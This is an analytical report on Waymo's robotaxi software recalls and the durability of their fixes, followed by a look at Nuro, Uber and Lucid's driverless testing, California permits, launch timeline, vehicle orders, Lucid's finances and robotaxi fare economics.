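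Each November recall covers 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers's account of the documents. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that at least one early report gave 3,871. That was the number in the June recall, and the reporter probably reused it before the new filings were available. The June recall covered only fifth-generation cars that could drive themselves on freeways. The November recalls also covered the sixth generation, and Waymo had added cars to its fleet since June.

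### Why hand signals are hard for the software

Drivers must obey an officer directing traffic, even if the traffic light shows something different. The software first has to tell the officer from a waving pedestrian. It then has to work out what the gesture means and whether it is meant for this car or the one in the next lane. Officers do not all use the same signals, and a raised palm can turn into a beckoning hand in less than a second.

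The car also has to stay stopped when a passing lorry blocks its view of the officer. A human driver would know that the officer was still there. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for an officer's hand signals, so the software apparently let the car go once it could no longer detect the officer.

If the software drops an instruction too soon, a passing truck can cancel an officer's order to stop. Engineers can make it hold instructions for longer, but if it holds them too long, the car may block an intersection after the officer has walked away. Remote assistants can help with unclear cases, but an officer in the middle of an intersection may expect the car to respond within a second or two.

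The traffic break on Interstate 280 was difficult for a similar reason. There were no cones, and the road beyond the patrol cars was open. A robotaxi must be able to go round stopped vehicles, or it would get stuck behind parked delivery vans. Here it had to recognise that the patrol cars were holding traffic back on purpose.

### Did the earlier fixes last?

The Next Web counted the June recall as Waymo's sixth, which would make the November filings its seventh and eighth:

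| Filed | Vehicles | Fault | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged the path of a towed pickup truck; two cars hit the same one | Installed before filing |
| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a telephone pole in an alley | Installed before filing |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Installed before filing |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus still had its red lights flashing | Installed before filing; NHTSA is reviewing it |
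| 1 May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes | Interim limits on where and when cars drive |
| 12 June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Installed in June; more entries from October |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No final fix; cars off freeways |
| 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for hand signals | Installed before filing |

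**School buses.** The first case in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates from 22 September 2025. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for school buses, then drove on while the buses' lights were still flashing or their stop arms were still out. Waymo also described features in the report that keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, so the software may have cleared the road when it should have waited. The company had received 12 citations. It installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025.

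On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, a formal review of whether a recall remedy works. It covers nearly 3,000 vehicles. Most of the known violations happened after Waymo had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal.

That is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems, because only about six weeks passed between the first reported case and the start of the update, while almost a year passed between the update and NHTSA's review. Even if the fix prevented most violations, there could be more after the update than before it, especially with a growing fleet. But children may be crossing the road in front of a stopped bus, so a fix that works only most of the time is a poor one. NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion, and it could press for a further recall if it finds the remedy inadequate.

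**Flooded roads.** On faster roads, a Waymo could detect a flooded lane, slow down and still drive into the water. The company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and all affected cars had these interim changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). In May it was still developing a permanent remedy. The limits can protect passengers by keeping cars away from floods that Waymo knows about, but they don't fix the software's failure to stop at flooded lanes.

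The June update, which was supposed to improve recognition of construction zones, has the weakest record, because failure to recognise a closed lane was part of the defect that Waymo reported in November. The later cases may have differed in their details, and a newer version of the software could have undone part of the improvement. Waymo has not published the freeway mileage needed to tell whether its cars entered these zones less often per mile.

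Waymo's safety process is arguably working. Its committee met within a day of both the April and May clusters, and the company took its cars off freeways in May without an order from the DMV. It then gave NHTSA a chronology of what had gone wrong and updated 3,871 cars in two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain thousands of human drivers. None of the 11 later entries caused a collision, and on surface streets Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

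Waymo's series of repairs is harder to defend. It changed its operations after the Phoenix cases, but a month later seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area. After the June update, cars were entering closed lanes again by October. The update of 6 November lasted three days. Waymo also appears to have been slower to withdraw the second time. In May it took its cars off freeways after seven entries in one day, but in the autumn it kept them there through eight incidents in about five weeks, until the DMV intervened. Waymo's crash statistics cannot settle the matter because they exclude freeways.

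The evidence suggests that the fault with closed lanes came back after Waymo repaired it. Waymo finds and reports these failures, but it has twice sent cars back to freeways with a fix that did not last. The hand-signal update is too recent to judge.

A few quiet weeks after Waymo's cars next return to freeways would not prove much. The last time, they began returning on 25 June, and the next entry in Waymo's filings came at least 14 weeks later, on or after 1 October.

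## From supervised tests to an empty driver's seat, December 2025 to November 2026

Nuro went from supervised driving in the Lucid Gravity on public roads in December 2025 to driverless tests in November 2026. Its driverless permit limits the Gravity to 45 mph, so Uber, Nuro and Lucid do not yet face Waymo's freeway problem when their cars drive empty.

### Supervised driving from December 2025

The first test cars arrived in September 2025. People were still driving them at the end of October, a Nuro spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025). In December Nuro let its software drive the cars in the Bay Area, with a safety operator in each one, according to Lucid (2026). These cars were engineering prototypes. A month later, the partners showed the version they intended to produce.

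Faisal (2026) reports in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver From Their Bay Area Robotaxi* that the cars drove around the clock in the Bay Area and Houston. Testing in Houston probably began later, since Lucid named only the Bay Area when it announced the start of the tests.

Nuro also tested the car on a closed course and in simulation. On a closed course, for example, engineers can test how the Gravity reacts to a child running out from behind a parked van by pulling a dummy into its path and measuring how the real brakes respond. They can test only a few combinations of speed and distance this way, but they can try thousands in simulation. The closed-course runs also help them check whether the simulated car brakes like the real one.

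In July 2025 the partners said Nuro's safety case would cover "dozens of categories" and draw on all three kinds of testing, according to the announcement on the law firm O'Melveny's website. They have not published the standard the car must meet in each category, or its results.

### Rides for Uber employees from April 2026

Uber employees began riding in the cars in early April 2026 (Electrek, 2026), and Nuro announced the rides on 13 April in *A Milestone Toward Robotaxi Deployment* (2026). According to Future Transport-News, selected employees ordered a Gravity through the Uber app and rode with a safety operator behind the wheel.

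One purpose was to test pickups and drop-offs, which The Next Web describes as among the hardest things a robotaxi does. The car has to stop legally near a passenger who may be on the wrong side of the street, without blocking a cycle lane or a driveway. If it stops too far away, the passenger may cancel.

Employee rides are an easier test than public rides because Uber's staff know the product is unfinished and probably understand the app better than most customers do. The operator can also sort out small problems, such as a door a passenger leaves open. Without an operator, the screens and the support staff have to do that.

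### Nuro's permits and their limits

In April, the DMV gave Nuro permission to test the Gravity without an operator, according to *California approves Nuro for autonomous robotaxi pilot testing* (Awan, 2026). The news came out in May, which may be why Faisal dates the permit to that month. The DMV adopted its 50,000-mile requirement on 28 April, so it may have judged Nuro's application under the older rules.

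On 22 April Nuro applied to the CPUC for a drivered pilot permit, which would let it carry the public free of charge with an operator on board. The application covered the Gravity and the Toyota Prius, an older test vehicle. Nuro also had to ask for an exemption, because its Gravitys had manufacturer registrations and the CPUC normally requires commercial ones (Nuro, 2026). It announced on 8 May that it had the permit.

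Nuro's four California permits have different limits. Those for the DMV permits come from the agency's current lists, as published by the California DMV (2026):

| Permit | Vehicles | Where | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV drivered testing | Gravity and Prius | Any public road in California | Safety operator in every car |
| DMV driverless testing | Gravity and Nuro's delivery robots | Santa Clara and San Mateo counties | 45 mph, day or night; light rain and light to moderate fog |
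| CPUC drivered pilot | Gravity and Prius, in Nuro's application | California | Safety operator on every trip; no fares |
| DMV deployment | Not named | Santa Clara and San Mateo counties | 25 to 35 mph, day or night; light rain and light to moderate fog |

Nuro already has a deployment permit from the DMV, but it received its first in 2020, five years before the Gravity programme began, and the permit's low speed limits suit delivery robots. After the Gravity received its driverless testing permit, Electrek's *Nuro secures California driverless permit for Lucid Gravity Uber robotaxis* reported that Nuro still needed a deployment permit for the robotaxi service and had not applied for one. Nuro had not applied for the CPUC's driverless permit either.

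San Francisco is outside the driverless area, which ends at the San Mateo County line. Nuro can still test the Gravity in the city and on freeways with an operator in the car.

Nuro had permission for driverless tests about seven months before the partners announced that the tests had started, so the DMV did not hold up this stage. A Nuro spokesperson, David Salguero, had told Electrek only that the tests would begin later in the year. During the supervised phase, Nuro also ran the Gravity without a driver on its closed course in Las Vegas, where it staged encounters with pedestrians and with drivers who failed to yield, according to Faisal.

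### Remote assistance and encounters with the police

Senator Edward Markey wrote to several self-driving companies, and Nuro described its remote assistance in its reply of 3 March 2026. Markey's office published the replies in one file, which opens with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Nuro said its assistants work in the United States and do not drive the cars directly. They send limited instructions, and the Nuro Driver is designed to override any that would create a risk. If the connection fails completely, the car brings itself to a safe state.

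The letter puts the total delay on the link at "just a few hundred milliseconds". At 45 mph, a car travels about 6 metres in 300 milliseconds. The delay hardly matters when an assistant suggests a way round a fallen branch, but it would matter a good deal to someone steering remotely.

Markey had also asked how often cars request help and how many assistants each company employs. Nuro withheld such details, citing security, privacy and commercial confidentiality, so outsiders cannot judge whether it has enough staff to avoid a backlog like the one that stranded Waymo's cars during San Francisco's power failure.

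A month later, Nuro gave a slightly different account of remote driving in its *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a guide for police and firefighters in Texas. If an officer stops an empty Gravity, the plan describes this sequence:

1. The car detects the emergency lights and siren and comes to a stop.
2. It disables its motors, locks its brakes and turns on its hazard lights.
3. The officer calls a hotline and reaches a remote operations specialist.
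4. If the officer wants the car moved, the specialist "may be able to maneuver the vehicle via teleoperation".
5. The car does not start driving itself again until the officer has told the specialist that it may.

The two accounts may be compatible, because the letter covers cars that are driving themselves and the officer's request comes after the car has left autonomous mode. But the plan also includes a remote operator taking control after snow, heavy rain or heavy fog forces a car to stop. Nuro has not said whether it plans to do this with the Gravity in California, where the operator would need a remote driver permit.

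After a crash, the Gravity does not try to drive itself, and Nuro sends staff and a tow truck.

### The announcement of 24 November

The partners said that driverless testing had begun in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, and that they would add more Bay Area cities in 2027. Employees will take the first driverless rides, which Samarth Kejriwal, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, expected "in the coming months". The partners plan to open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027, later than they first intended. Maxwell reports that Houston should be the next American market that year.

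All four cities are in Santa Clara County, so the tests began in a small part of the permitted area. Nuro already knew most of that part well. In 2024 the DMV let it test driverless vehicles in Los Altos, Menlo Park, Mountain View and Palo Alto, according to NVIDIA. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Nuro was soon running vehicles with nobody inside in two of those cities at up to 35 mph. Starting on familiar streets makes sense for a new car, but success there is weaker evidence that Nuro can enter a new city quickly.

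The number of cars driving empty is unclear. Kothari's *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* puts more than 100 Gravitys in the driverless tests, but gives the same figure for the cars that had been testing with operators in San Francisco and Houston. Other reports give similar totals for the whole engineering fleet. The Next Web counted 100 cars across several states in April, and Future Transport-News counted nearly 100 in May. Electrek's figure of 75 was probably out of date, because Lucid had finished delivering the test cars in February, according to another announcement on O'Melveny's website.

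The Houston cars still had operators in November, according to reporting cited by GeekRadar. If they belong to the same fleet of about 100, fewer than that are running without operators in the Bay Area. The number could be much lower, since a company would normally take the operators out of a few cars first.

Kothari also reports that the cars in the driverless tests have newer hardware and software than those in the previous phase. The upgrades should improve the cars, but they also make the earlier supervised miles less useful as evidence. If Nuro moved a sensor or changed how the software combines sensor data, for example, it would have to check that the new version still handled the situations the old one handled well.

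### Miles, interventions and crashes

The partners did not publish how many miles the Gravity had driven without an operator, how often operators had intervened before that, or how many crashes the cars had been in. Nuro reported 1.7 million autonomous miles for all its vehicles in its letter to Markey and now reports more than 2 million, but neither figure shows how many of those miles were in a Gravity or how many were driverless.

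California's public data adds little so far. Companies that test there have had to file annual reports of disengagements, when an operator took control because of a technical failure or a safety concern. The latest reports cover 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). Nuro started supervised autonomous driving in the Gravity in December 2025, so its figures for that period are for other vehicles. The DMV also posts individual collision reports, but calculating a crash rate also requires the miles driven.

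Even a full set of disengagement reports for the Gravity would be hard to interpret. For example, two companies might each test for 100,000 miles. At the first, operators take over 50 times, usually because a car is passing a parked lorry a little too closely, and simulations show that one of those cases would have ended in a crash. At the second, managers discourage unnecessary interventions, and operators take over only five times, but three of those cases would have ended in crashes. The first company's disengagement rate is ten times as high, even though its software would have crashed a third as often if operators hadn't taken over.

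The rate also depends on where the cars drive. A car in quiet suburbs will need less help than one in central San Francisco, so a company can lower its rate by choosing easier routes. The reports leave out tests in other states, so Nuro's miles in Houston would not count. They also leave out cars operating under deployment permits, which removes most of Waymo's driving. The measure works differently once the operator leaves the car, because nobody is there to take over. The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

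In February 2026 the DMV planned to replace disengagement reports with more specific measures, including traffic violations, driving system failures, cars that got stuck and hard braking. Braking would count as hard if the car slowed at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, lost at least 3 m/s of speed, and was on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The Gravity's stop for a pedestrian in the earlier example, at 2 m/s², would not count.

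These measures should be harder to influence through instructions to operators, but they still need interpretation. Braking hard, for example, is the right response when another driver runs a red light.

### What a million miles without a crash would show

Suppose Nuro tests 100 empty cars for 100 days, each car drives 100 miles a day, and nobody is injured in a crash involving one of them. The fleet would cover one million miles.

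The fleet might have been lucky, so its true rate of injury crashes could still be well above zero. If crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). Statisticians often rule out any rate that would produce no crashes less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3, so the highest rate not ruled out is about 3 divided by the number of miles, a shortcut called the rule of three. For one million miles without an injury crash, the limit is about 3 crashes per million miles.

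The rule applies separately to each type of crash, so a fleet that has had several scrapes can still use it for injury crashes if it has had none. For each type, the table compares the limit with the human crash rate and shows how far the fleet would have to drive without such a crash to bring the limit down to that rate. The injury rates are the human benchmarks from Waymo's safety statistics, and the death rate is about 1.2 per 100 million miles. The rate for minor crashes is an assumption, because drivers report so few of them.

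| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Limit after one million clean miles | Clean miles needed to match the human rate | Time needed by this fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor crash | 20 (assumed) | Below the human rate | 150,000 | 15 days |
| Injury, San Francisco | 6.71 | Below the human rate | 447,000 | 45 days |
| Injury, average of Waymo's five areas | 3.77 | Slightly below the human rate | 796,000 | 80 days |
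| Injury, Phoenix | 1.95 | Above the human rate | 1.54 million | 154 days |
| Death | 0.012 | 250 times the human rate | 250 million | 68 years |

A million clean miles would be good evidence that the Gravity has fewer minor crashes than human drivers, but almost no evidence about deaths. Whether it would be good evidence of fewer injuries depends on the human injury rate used for comparison. The four test cities are mostly suburban, so their rate is probably well below San Francisco's. If it is close to Phoenix's, a million miles would be too few.

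A fleet with Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would have only a 51% chance of driving a million miles without one, and a fleet only as safe as Phoenix's human drivers would have a 14% chance. A single injury crash would raise the limit from 3 to about 4.7 per million miles, above the average human rate in Waymo's five areas.

The result also depends heavily on the number of empty cars, which the partners have not disclosed. With 10 cars instead of 100, the fleet would cover 100,000 miles and the limit would be 30 crashes per million miles, which is too high to show even that the cars had fewer minor crashes than people.

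California's minimum for a deployment permit is lower still, at 50,000 driverless miles. If a fleet drives that far without a crash, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its crash rate at 60 per million miles, three times the assumed human rate for minor crashes. That mileage alone is weak evidence of safety, so the safety case has to rely heavily on simulation and closed-course results.

The calculation assumes that the crash rate stays the same throughout the test, but Nuro will probably update the software several times in 100 days. It also assumes that the test roads resemble those the service will eventually use. A clean record at up to 45 mph in four Silicon Valley cities would be poor evidence of safety in central San Francisco and no evidence of safety on freeways.

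Crashes may not be independent either, because cars that share software can fail together, as Waymo's did in closed freeway lanes. Nuro's cars could drive a million miles without encountering an arrangement of cones or flashing lights that their software misinterprets, and then several could make the same mistake on the same night.

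## Can the partners launch by March 2027 and build tens of thousands of cars?

When Uber, Nuro and Lucid announced their driverless tests, they had 127 days until the end of March 2027. In that time they want to carry employees and then open the service to the public, which requires permits they did not have when the tests began. Lucid also has to start building the cars Uber has ordered, at a factory that cut one of its two shifts in June.

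### How the launch date moved

In July 2025 the partners expected to open in a major American city "later next year", according to the announcement on O'Melveny's website. That October they named the Bay Area and kept the 2026 date (Bloomberg). In April 2026 Lucid was still preparing to launch that year (Lucid, 2026). The announcement of 24 November moved the public launch to the first quarter of 2027.

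The partners do not appear to have explained the delay, and Kothari reports the new date without giving a reason. The DMV probably did not cause the delay, since Nuro held its permit for about seven months before the driverless tests began. The upgrades to the cars' hardware and software may explain part of the delay.

### The permits still missing

Nuro said in May that it was one of five companies in California with permits both to test without an operator and to carry the public with an operator. EVMagz points out that those permits do not let Nuro give passengers driverless rides or charge fares.

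| Permit | Agency | What it would add | Status in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment permit covering the Gravity | DMV | An end to the DMV's ban on fares | Not applied for |
| Driverless pilot permit | CPUC | Free driverless rides for the public | Not applied for |
| Driverless deployment permit | CPUC | Paid driverless rides for the public | Not applied for |

The partners need both deployment permits to sell driverless rides. Electrek reported in May that Nuro had not applied. Nuro may have applied since, but before November it could not have had many driverless miles in the Gravity to show the DMV.

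Nuro might save some time by adding the Gravity to its existing deployment permit. An amendment would take 25,000 test miles instead of 50,000, but the DMV might not accept a passenger SUV on a permit for slow delivery vehicles.

The launch will also probably cover only part of the San Francisco Bay Area. Nuro would need the DMV to extend its driverless testing permit to San Francisco before it could sell driverless rides there.

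### How long Waymo, Cruise and Zoox took

Nobody has gone from driverless testing to paid driverless rides in California as quickly as the partners intend to:

| Company | Driverless testing permit | Permission for paid driverless rides | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | October 2018 | August 2023 | 58 months |
| Cruise | October 2020 | June 2022 | 20 months |
| Zoox | February 2023, for its own robotaxi | Still planning a paid San Francisco service in May 2026 | More than 39 months |
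| Nuro, with the Gravity | April 2026 | Needed by March 2027 | 11 months |

Waymo took a little under a year and a half to get from its first driverless rides in San Francisco to permission to charge for them. Its permit dates make the interval look longer because it kept operators in its cars there until 2022. Cruise took about the same time, starting from its first driverless tests in the city at the end of 2020. The partners have allowed themselves about four months for this step.

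Zoox is a poor comparison for the Gravity, which keeps its steering wheel and pedals. Zoox's robotaxi has neither, so the company had to deal with federal safety standards written for cars that have them. By November 2026, Kothari counted Zoox among the few companies selling driverless rides in the United States, but that count was not specific to California.

Nuro might also move faster than Waymo and Cruise did for other reasons. Both companies went through a CPUC process that the commission had never used before. They also began in San Francisco, where city officials fought their expansion in 2023, while Nuro is starting in quieter suburbs at no more than 45 mph. Nuro has also obtained a deployment permit before, in 2020, about eight months after its driverless testing permit, though that was for slow delivery vehicles that carried no passengers.

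Other changes work against Nuro, including the DMV's stricter rules of April 2026. Even Waymo, which has been through the CPUC's process before, waited 198 days for its most recent approval. The commission will also consider Nuro's application soon after the DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an imminent hazard, which could make officials more careful with a newcomer.

### The fastest schedule that meets the date

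Suppose that Nuro starts from zero on 24 November with 10 empty cars, each driving 100 miles a day, and that both agencies work as quickly as they plausibly could:

| Step | Assumption | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless tests begin | Day of the announcement | 24 November 2026 |
| Nuro reaches 50,000 miles | 10 cars for 50 days | 13 January 2027 |
| DMV approves deployment | Minimum 30 days' public notice, no further questions | 12 February 2027 |
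| CPUC approves paid rides | 42 days, as in Waymo's fastest expansion | 26 March 2027 |

This schedule works with five days to spare, but the last step is very optimistic. It allows 42 days, which is how long an expansion request took. Nuro's first request would need a vote of the commissioners, and the first requests from Cruise and Waymo took 209 and 241 days. If Nuro's took 209 days, paid rides could begin on 9 September 2027.

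With 100 cars, Nuro could finish the 50,000 miles in five days, but a 209-day review would still delay the first fare until late July.

Paid driverless rides by the end of March are therefore unlikely, unless Nuro applied earlier than reported or the commissioners move much faster than before. The partners could still give the public free rides by then, with an operator under Nuro's current permit or without one under a driverless pilot permit. Free rides might count as a public launch, but Kothari describes a paid service.

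### From 20,000 cars to 35,000

Lucid's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of public companies, describe Uber's order differently from most coverage, which says it grew from 20,000 Lucids to at least 35,000. Electrek described all 35,000 as Gravitys.

Under the first contract, Uber and the fleet operators it chooses agreed to buy at least 20,000 Gravity robotaxis, according to Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2025). They have six years from the start of production, which Lucid aimed to begin in late 2026. The second contract commits them to buying at least 25,000 robotaxis based on Lucid's planned midsize car, over six years from a production start in late 2028 (Lucid's *Form 8-K*, 14 April 2026).

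Those two minimums add up to 45,000, but the April filing gives a total of 35,000. The difference comes from "offset provisions" in the first contract, which let the midsize order replace some of the Gravitys. By subtraction, Uber is now committed to 10,000 Gravitys, half as many as before.

| | July 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of Gravity robotaxis | 20,000 | 10,000, by subtraction |
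| Minimum number of midsize robotaxis | None | 25,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 35,000 |
| Uber's total investment in Lucid | $300 million | $500 million |

So the larger order also postponed much of the buying. More than two-thirds of the cars are now a midsize model that Lucid does not plan to build as a robotaxi for another two years. This makes sense for Uber because the midsize car should be much cheaper. Lucid plans a starting price below $50,000 for the ordinary version, according to the announcement that O'Melveny (2026) republished. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in the announcement that the midsize car offered a clearer path to "stronger unit economics", meaning a better return on each vehicle.

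### How binding the order is

The guaranteed minimum in the filings applies only if Lucid meets volume requirements and quality thresholds, delivers on time and keeps producing the ordinary version of each car. For midsize robotaxis sold abroad, Lucid must also obtain and keep the necessary permits.

The requirement to keep building the ordinary cars makes Uber's order depend partly on Lucid's sales to private buyers. If those buyers stopped buying the Gravity and Lucid dropped it, Uber could argue that it no longer had to take the remaining robotaxis. Uber's commitment is firmer than a statement of intent, but it doesn't guarantee 35,000 sales.

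The contract also provides for binding forecasts and separate purchase orders, so Uber does not have to take the same number of cars every year. Lucid withheld parts of the public copy as confidential. BamSEC, a database of company filings, lists an "Amendment #1" to the second contract, which shows that the two companies have since changed it, so the April figures may not be the latest.

### Uber's investment, and the larger Saudi one

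In July 2025, Uber agreed to invest $300 million in Lucid, partly to pay for designing and building the robotaxi. The investment would give Uber about 5% of the company, according to Capital Brief. Uber committed another $200 million in April 2026, and Electrek put its stake at 11.5% the following month. Uber also invested several hundred million dollars in Nuro, according to The Next Web.

In April, Uber paid $200 million for 24,038,462 Lucid shares, or $8.32 each. By 6 October the share price had halved to $4.16. Uber cannot sell those shares without Lucid's consent until 18 months after the purchase, so it has a financial reason to want Lucid to survive, besides needing its cars.

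Lucid's survival depends more on Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, its majority owner through an affiliate. The fund invested $550 million in April, on top of its loans. By late August, Lucid had borrowed $1.7 billion from the fund's affiliate and could borrow about $800 million more, according to Lucid's *Form 8-K* (2026) of that month.

### Lucid's output and cash

Lucid built 5,500 cars in the first quarter of 2026 but delivered only 3,093. In April, Lucid (2026) said this was partly because a fault in the Gravity's second-row seats had disrupted deliveries for 29 days. It still expected to build 25,000 to 27,000 cars during the year.

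By October, that target was out of reach. Lucid built 2,954 cars in the third quarter, 38% fewer than in the second (Dnistran, 2026, *Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory*). That implies about 4,800 cars in the second quarter and 13,200 over the first nine months. To reach even 25,000, Lucid would have to build nearly 12,000 in the fourth quarter, four times its third-quarter output.

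Lucid cut output on purpose. It dropped one of the two shifts at its Arizona factory in June and sold cars it had already built, delivering 3,806 in the third quarter. The factory has made more cars before, so it probably could again. Lucid's immediate problem is a shortage of buyers, which a large robotaxi order would ease.

Lucid's money is a harder constraint. In the third quarter, the company had revenue of $350 million and an adjusted loss of $2.30 a share, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026). The October share price and market value imply about 394 million shares, which puts the total adjusted loss at roughly $900 million. However, Lucid (2026) announced on 9 November that it had used 30% less cash than in the second quarter.

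At the same time, the Saudi fund added $1.75 billion to its loan. That raised the money Lucid has or can borrow to $3.75 billion, enough to last into the fourth quarter of 2027. Lucid plans to launch the midsize car for ordinary buyers in the second half of that year, and the robotaxi version would follow about a year later. Lucid will therefore almost certainly need more money before it builds the first of the 25,000 midsize robotaxis, unless it starts making money much sooner than its results suggest.

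Lucid should be starting production of the Gravity robotaxi about now if it is meeting its late-2026 target. On 25 November, AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026), an automated summary of news coverage, still listed fleet production as a later step. The partners would not have to wait for fleet production to begin a limited launch, because they already have about 100 test cars.

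Kothari's publication, InsideEVs, has also reported that Lucid and Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing company that competes with Uber in Europe, want to put more than 25,000 robotaxis on European roads. Together with Uber's separate order, that would come to about 60,000 vehicles, more than four times as many as Lucid built in the first nine months of 2026.

### How many cars a year does the order require?

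The two production periods overlap, so dividing 35,000 by six gives a misleading picture of the first years. Assume that production starts on time, that Uber buys exactly the minimum and that Lucid delivers each model evenly over its six years:

| Period | Gravitys a year | Midsize robotaxis a year | Total a year | Fleet at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 to late 2028 | 1,667 | 0 | 1,667 | 3,333 |
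| Late 2028 to late 2032 | 1,667 | 4,167 | 5,833 | 26,667 |
| Late 2032 to late 2034 | 0 | 4,167 | 4,167 | 35,000 |

Lucid can probably build enough robotaxis for the first two years. Even with one shift, it would build about 11,800 cars a year at its third-quarter pace, and the robotaxis would take up 14% of that output. From late 2028 they would take up half of it. Lucid should have a second model in production by then, so this comparison only indicates how much its output has to grow.

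If Bolt bought 25,000 cars over the same six years as Uber's midsize order, Lucid would need to build about 10,000 robotaxis a year at the peak, in addition to cars for private buyers. The robotaxis alone would equal 85% of its current production rate.

At these rates, Uber's Lucid fleet would pass 4,488 cars, the number in Waymo's November recalls, in early 2029. It would reach 20,000, Waymo's goal for the end of 2027, in late 2031. Uber could order faster than the minimum, and Waymo could miss its goal, but the contracts alone do not put Uber on course to catch Waymo this decade. The calculation assumes every car stays in service. If the first Gravitys wear out after five years, Uber will be replacing them well before the last midsize cars arrive.

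### How many fares would pay for one car?

Uber and Lucid have not published the price of the robotaxi. In July 2025 the Financial Times estimated the order for 20,000 cars, including Nuro's sensors, at roughly $2 billion, according to Capital Brief. That is about $100,000 per car, or about $18,000 more than the ordinary Gravity's starting price of $81,750.

The number of fares a day that would pay for a car is its cost per day plus its fixed daily expenses, divided by what is left of each fare after the expenses of the trip. For the example, assume:

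- The car costs $100,000 and works 350 days a year for five years, so its purchase price comes to $57 a day.
- Insurance, parking, repairs and remote staff cost $60 a day, however many passengers it carries.
- Electricity, cleaning and wear cost $5 a trip, including the empty miles between passengers.
- The average fare is $19.69, which is what Obi found for Waymo in the Bay Area in December 2025.

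The car then has to earn $117 a day, and each trip leaves $14.69 towards it. That takes eight fares a day. The running costs are guesses, so it helps to change one assumption at a time:

| Case | Purchase price per day | Fares needed a day |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity robotaxi, as above | $57 | 8 |
| Midsize robotaxi at $68,000 ($50,000 plus $18,000 of equipment) | $39 | 7 |
| Gravity robotaxi at $150,000 | $86 | 10 |
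| Gravity robotaxi that lasts three years | $95 | 11 |
| Average fare of $8.17, as for Tesla's Bay Area service | $57 | 37 |

Waymo's cars are busy enough to meet all of these targets except the last. In May, Electrek reported that Waymo was providing about 500,000 paid trips a week with more than 3,000 cars, or up to 24 trips a day per car. If a Gravity could match that rate, an average fare above about $10 would pay for the car under these assumptions.

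Doubling the Gravity's price would therefore hurt the partners less than a fall in fares to Tesla's level. Fares could well fall, since Waymo plans thousands more cars and Tesla has charged less than half as much. The cheaper midsize car would help a little in a price war, but at $8.17 a ride it would still need 31 fares a day.

The example leaves out Nuro's licence fee, taxes and the cost of running Uber's app. A fee of $3 a ride would raise the first result from 8 fares to 10. The example also assumes that riders fill the car from its first day, but a new service limited to 45 mph in a few suburbs will probably start well below Waymo's 24 trips.

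By the same estimates, 10,000 Gravitys would cost $1 billion and 25,000 midsize robotaxis would cost $1.7 billion. Uber's enlarged order has 75% more cars than the original but would cost only about 35% more.

### Many suppliers on one app

Uber does not want to depend on Nuro and Lucid either. It has agreements with more than a dozen robotaxi makers, by AiSeek's count. Its app offers Waymo and Zoox rides in some cities, and it has invested in Verne, which opened a paid robotaxi service in Zagreb, Croatia, in April 2026. Uber plans to have 100,000 driverless vehicles in the United States, up to 35,000 of them with Nuro's software, according to Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads*. Lucid describes the 35,000 as a worldwide fleet, so the American share may be smaller.

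With several suppliers, Uber can keep its service running if one fails or withdraws its cars after a recall. It can also make them compete on price. This works less well if one supplier has most of the cars and can reach customers directly, as Waymo does.

### Waymo's move away from Uber

Waymo and Uber have worked together in three cities. Popa (2026) reported in June, in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*, that Waymo's cars had left Uber's app in Phoenix after a three-year pilot. In Austin and Atlanta, riders can book a Waymo only through Uber until Waymo opens its own app there in January 2028.

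Uber confirmed in July 2026 that Waymo had given notice to end Uber's exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta, and Uber's shares fell by more than 4% (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*). The contract should run until May 2028 (Huang, 2026, *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle intensifies*). Waymo plans to take direct bookings in its own app from January 2028, and Uber plans to keep offering Waymo rides while the contract lasts (EconoTimes, 2026, *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028*), so riders should have a choice of apps for about four months.

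Waymo and Uber had been quarrelling over the quality of the service. Waymo criticised how Uber routed and cleaned the cars, and Uber complained that it had too little freedom in deploying them, according to a Financial Times report summarised in IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026). The report's sources blamed Uber's routing for a group of Waymos getting lost in Atlanta in May. Uber wrote to Waymo about cars that had illegally passed school buses.

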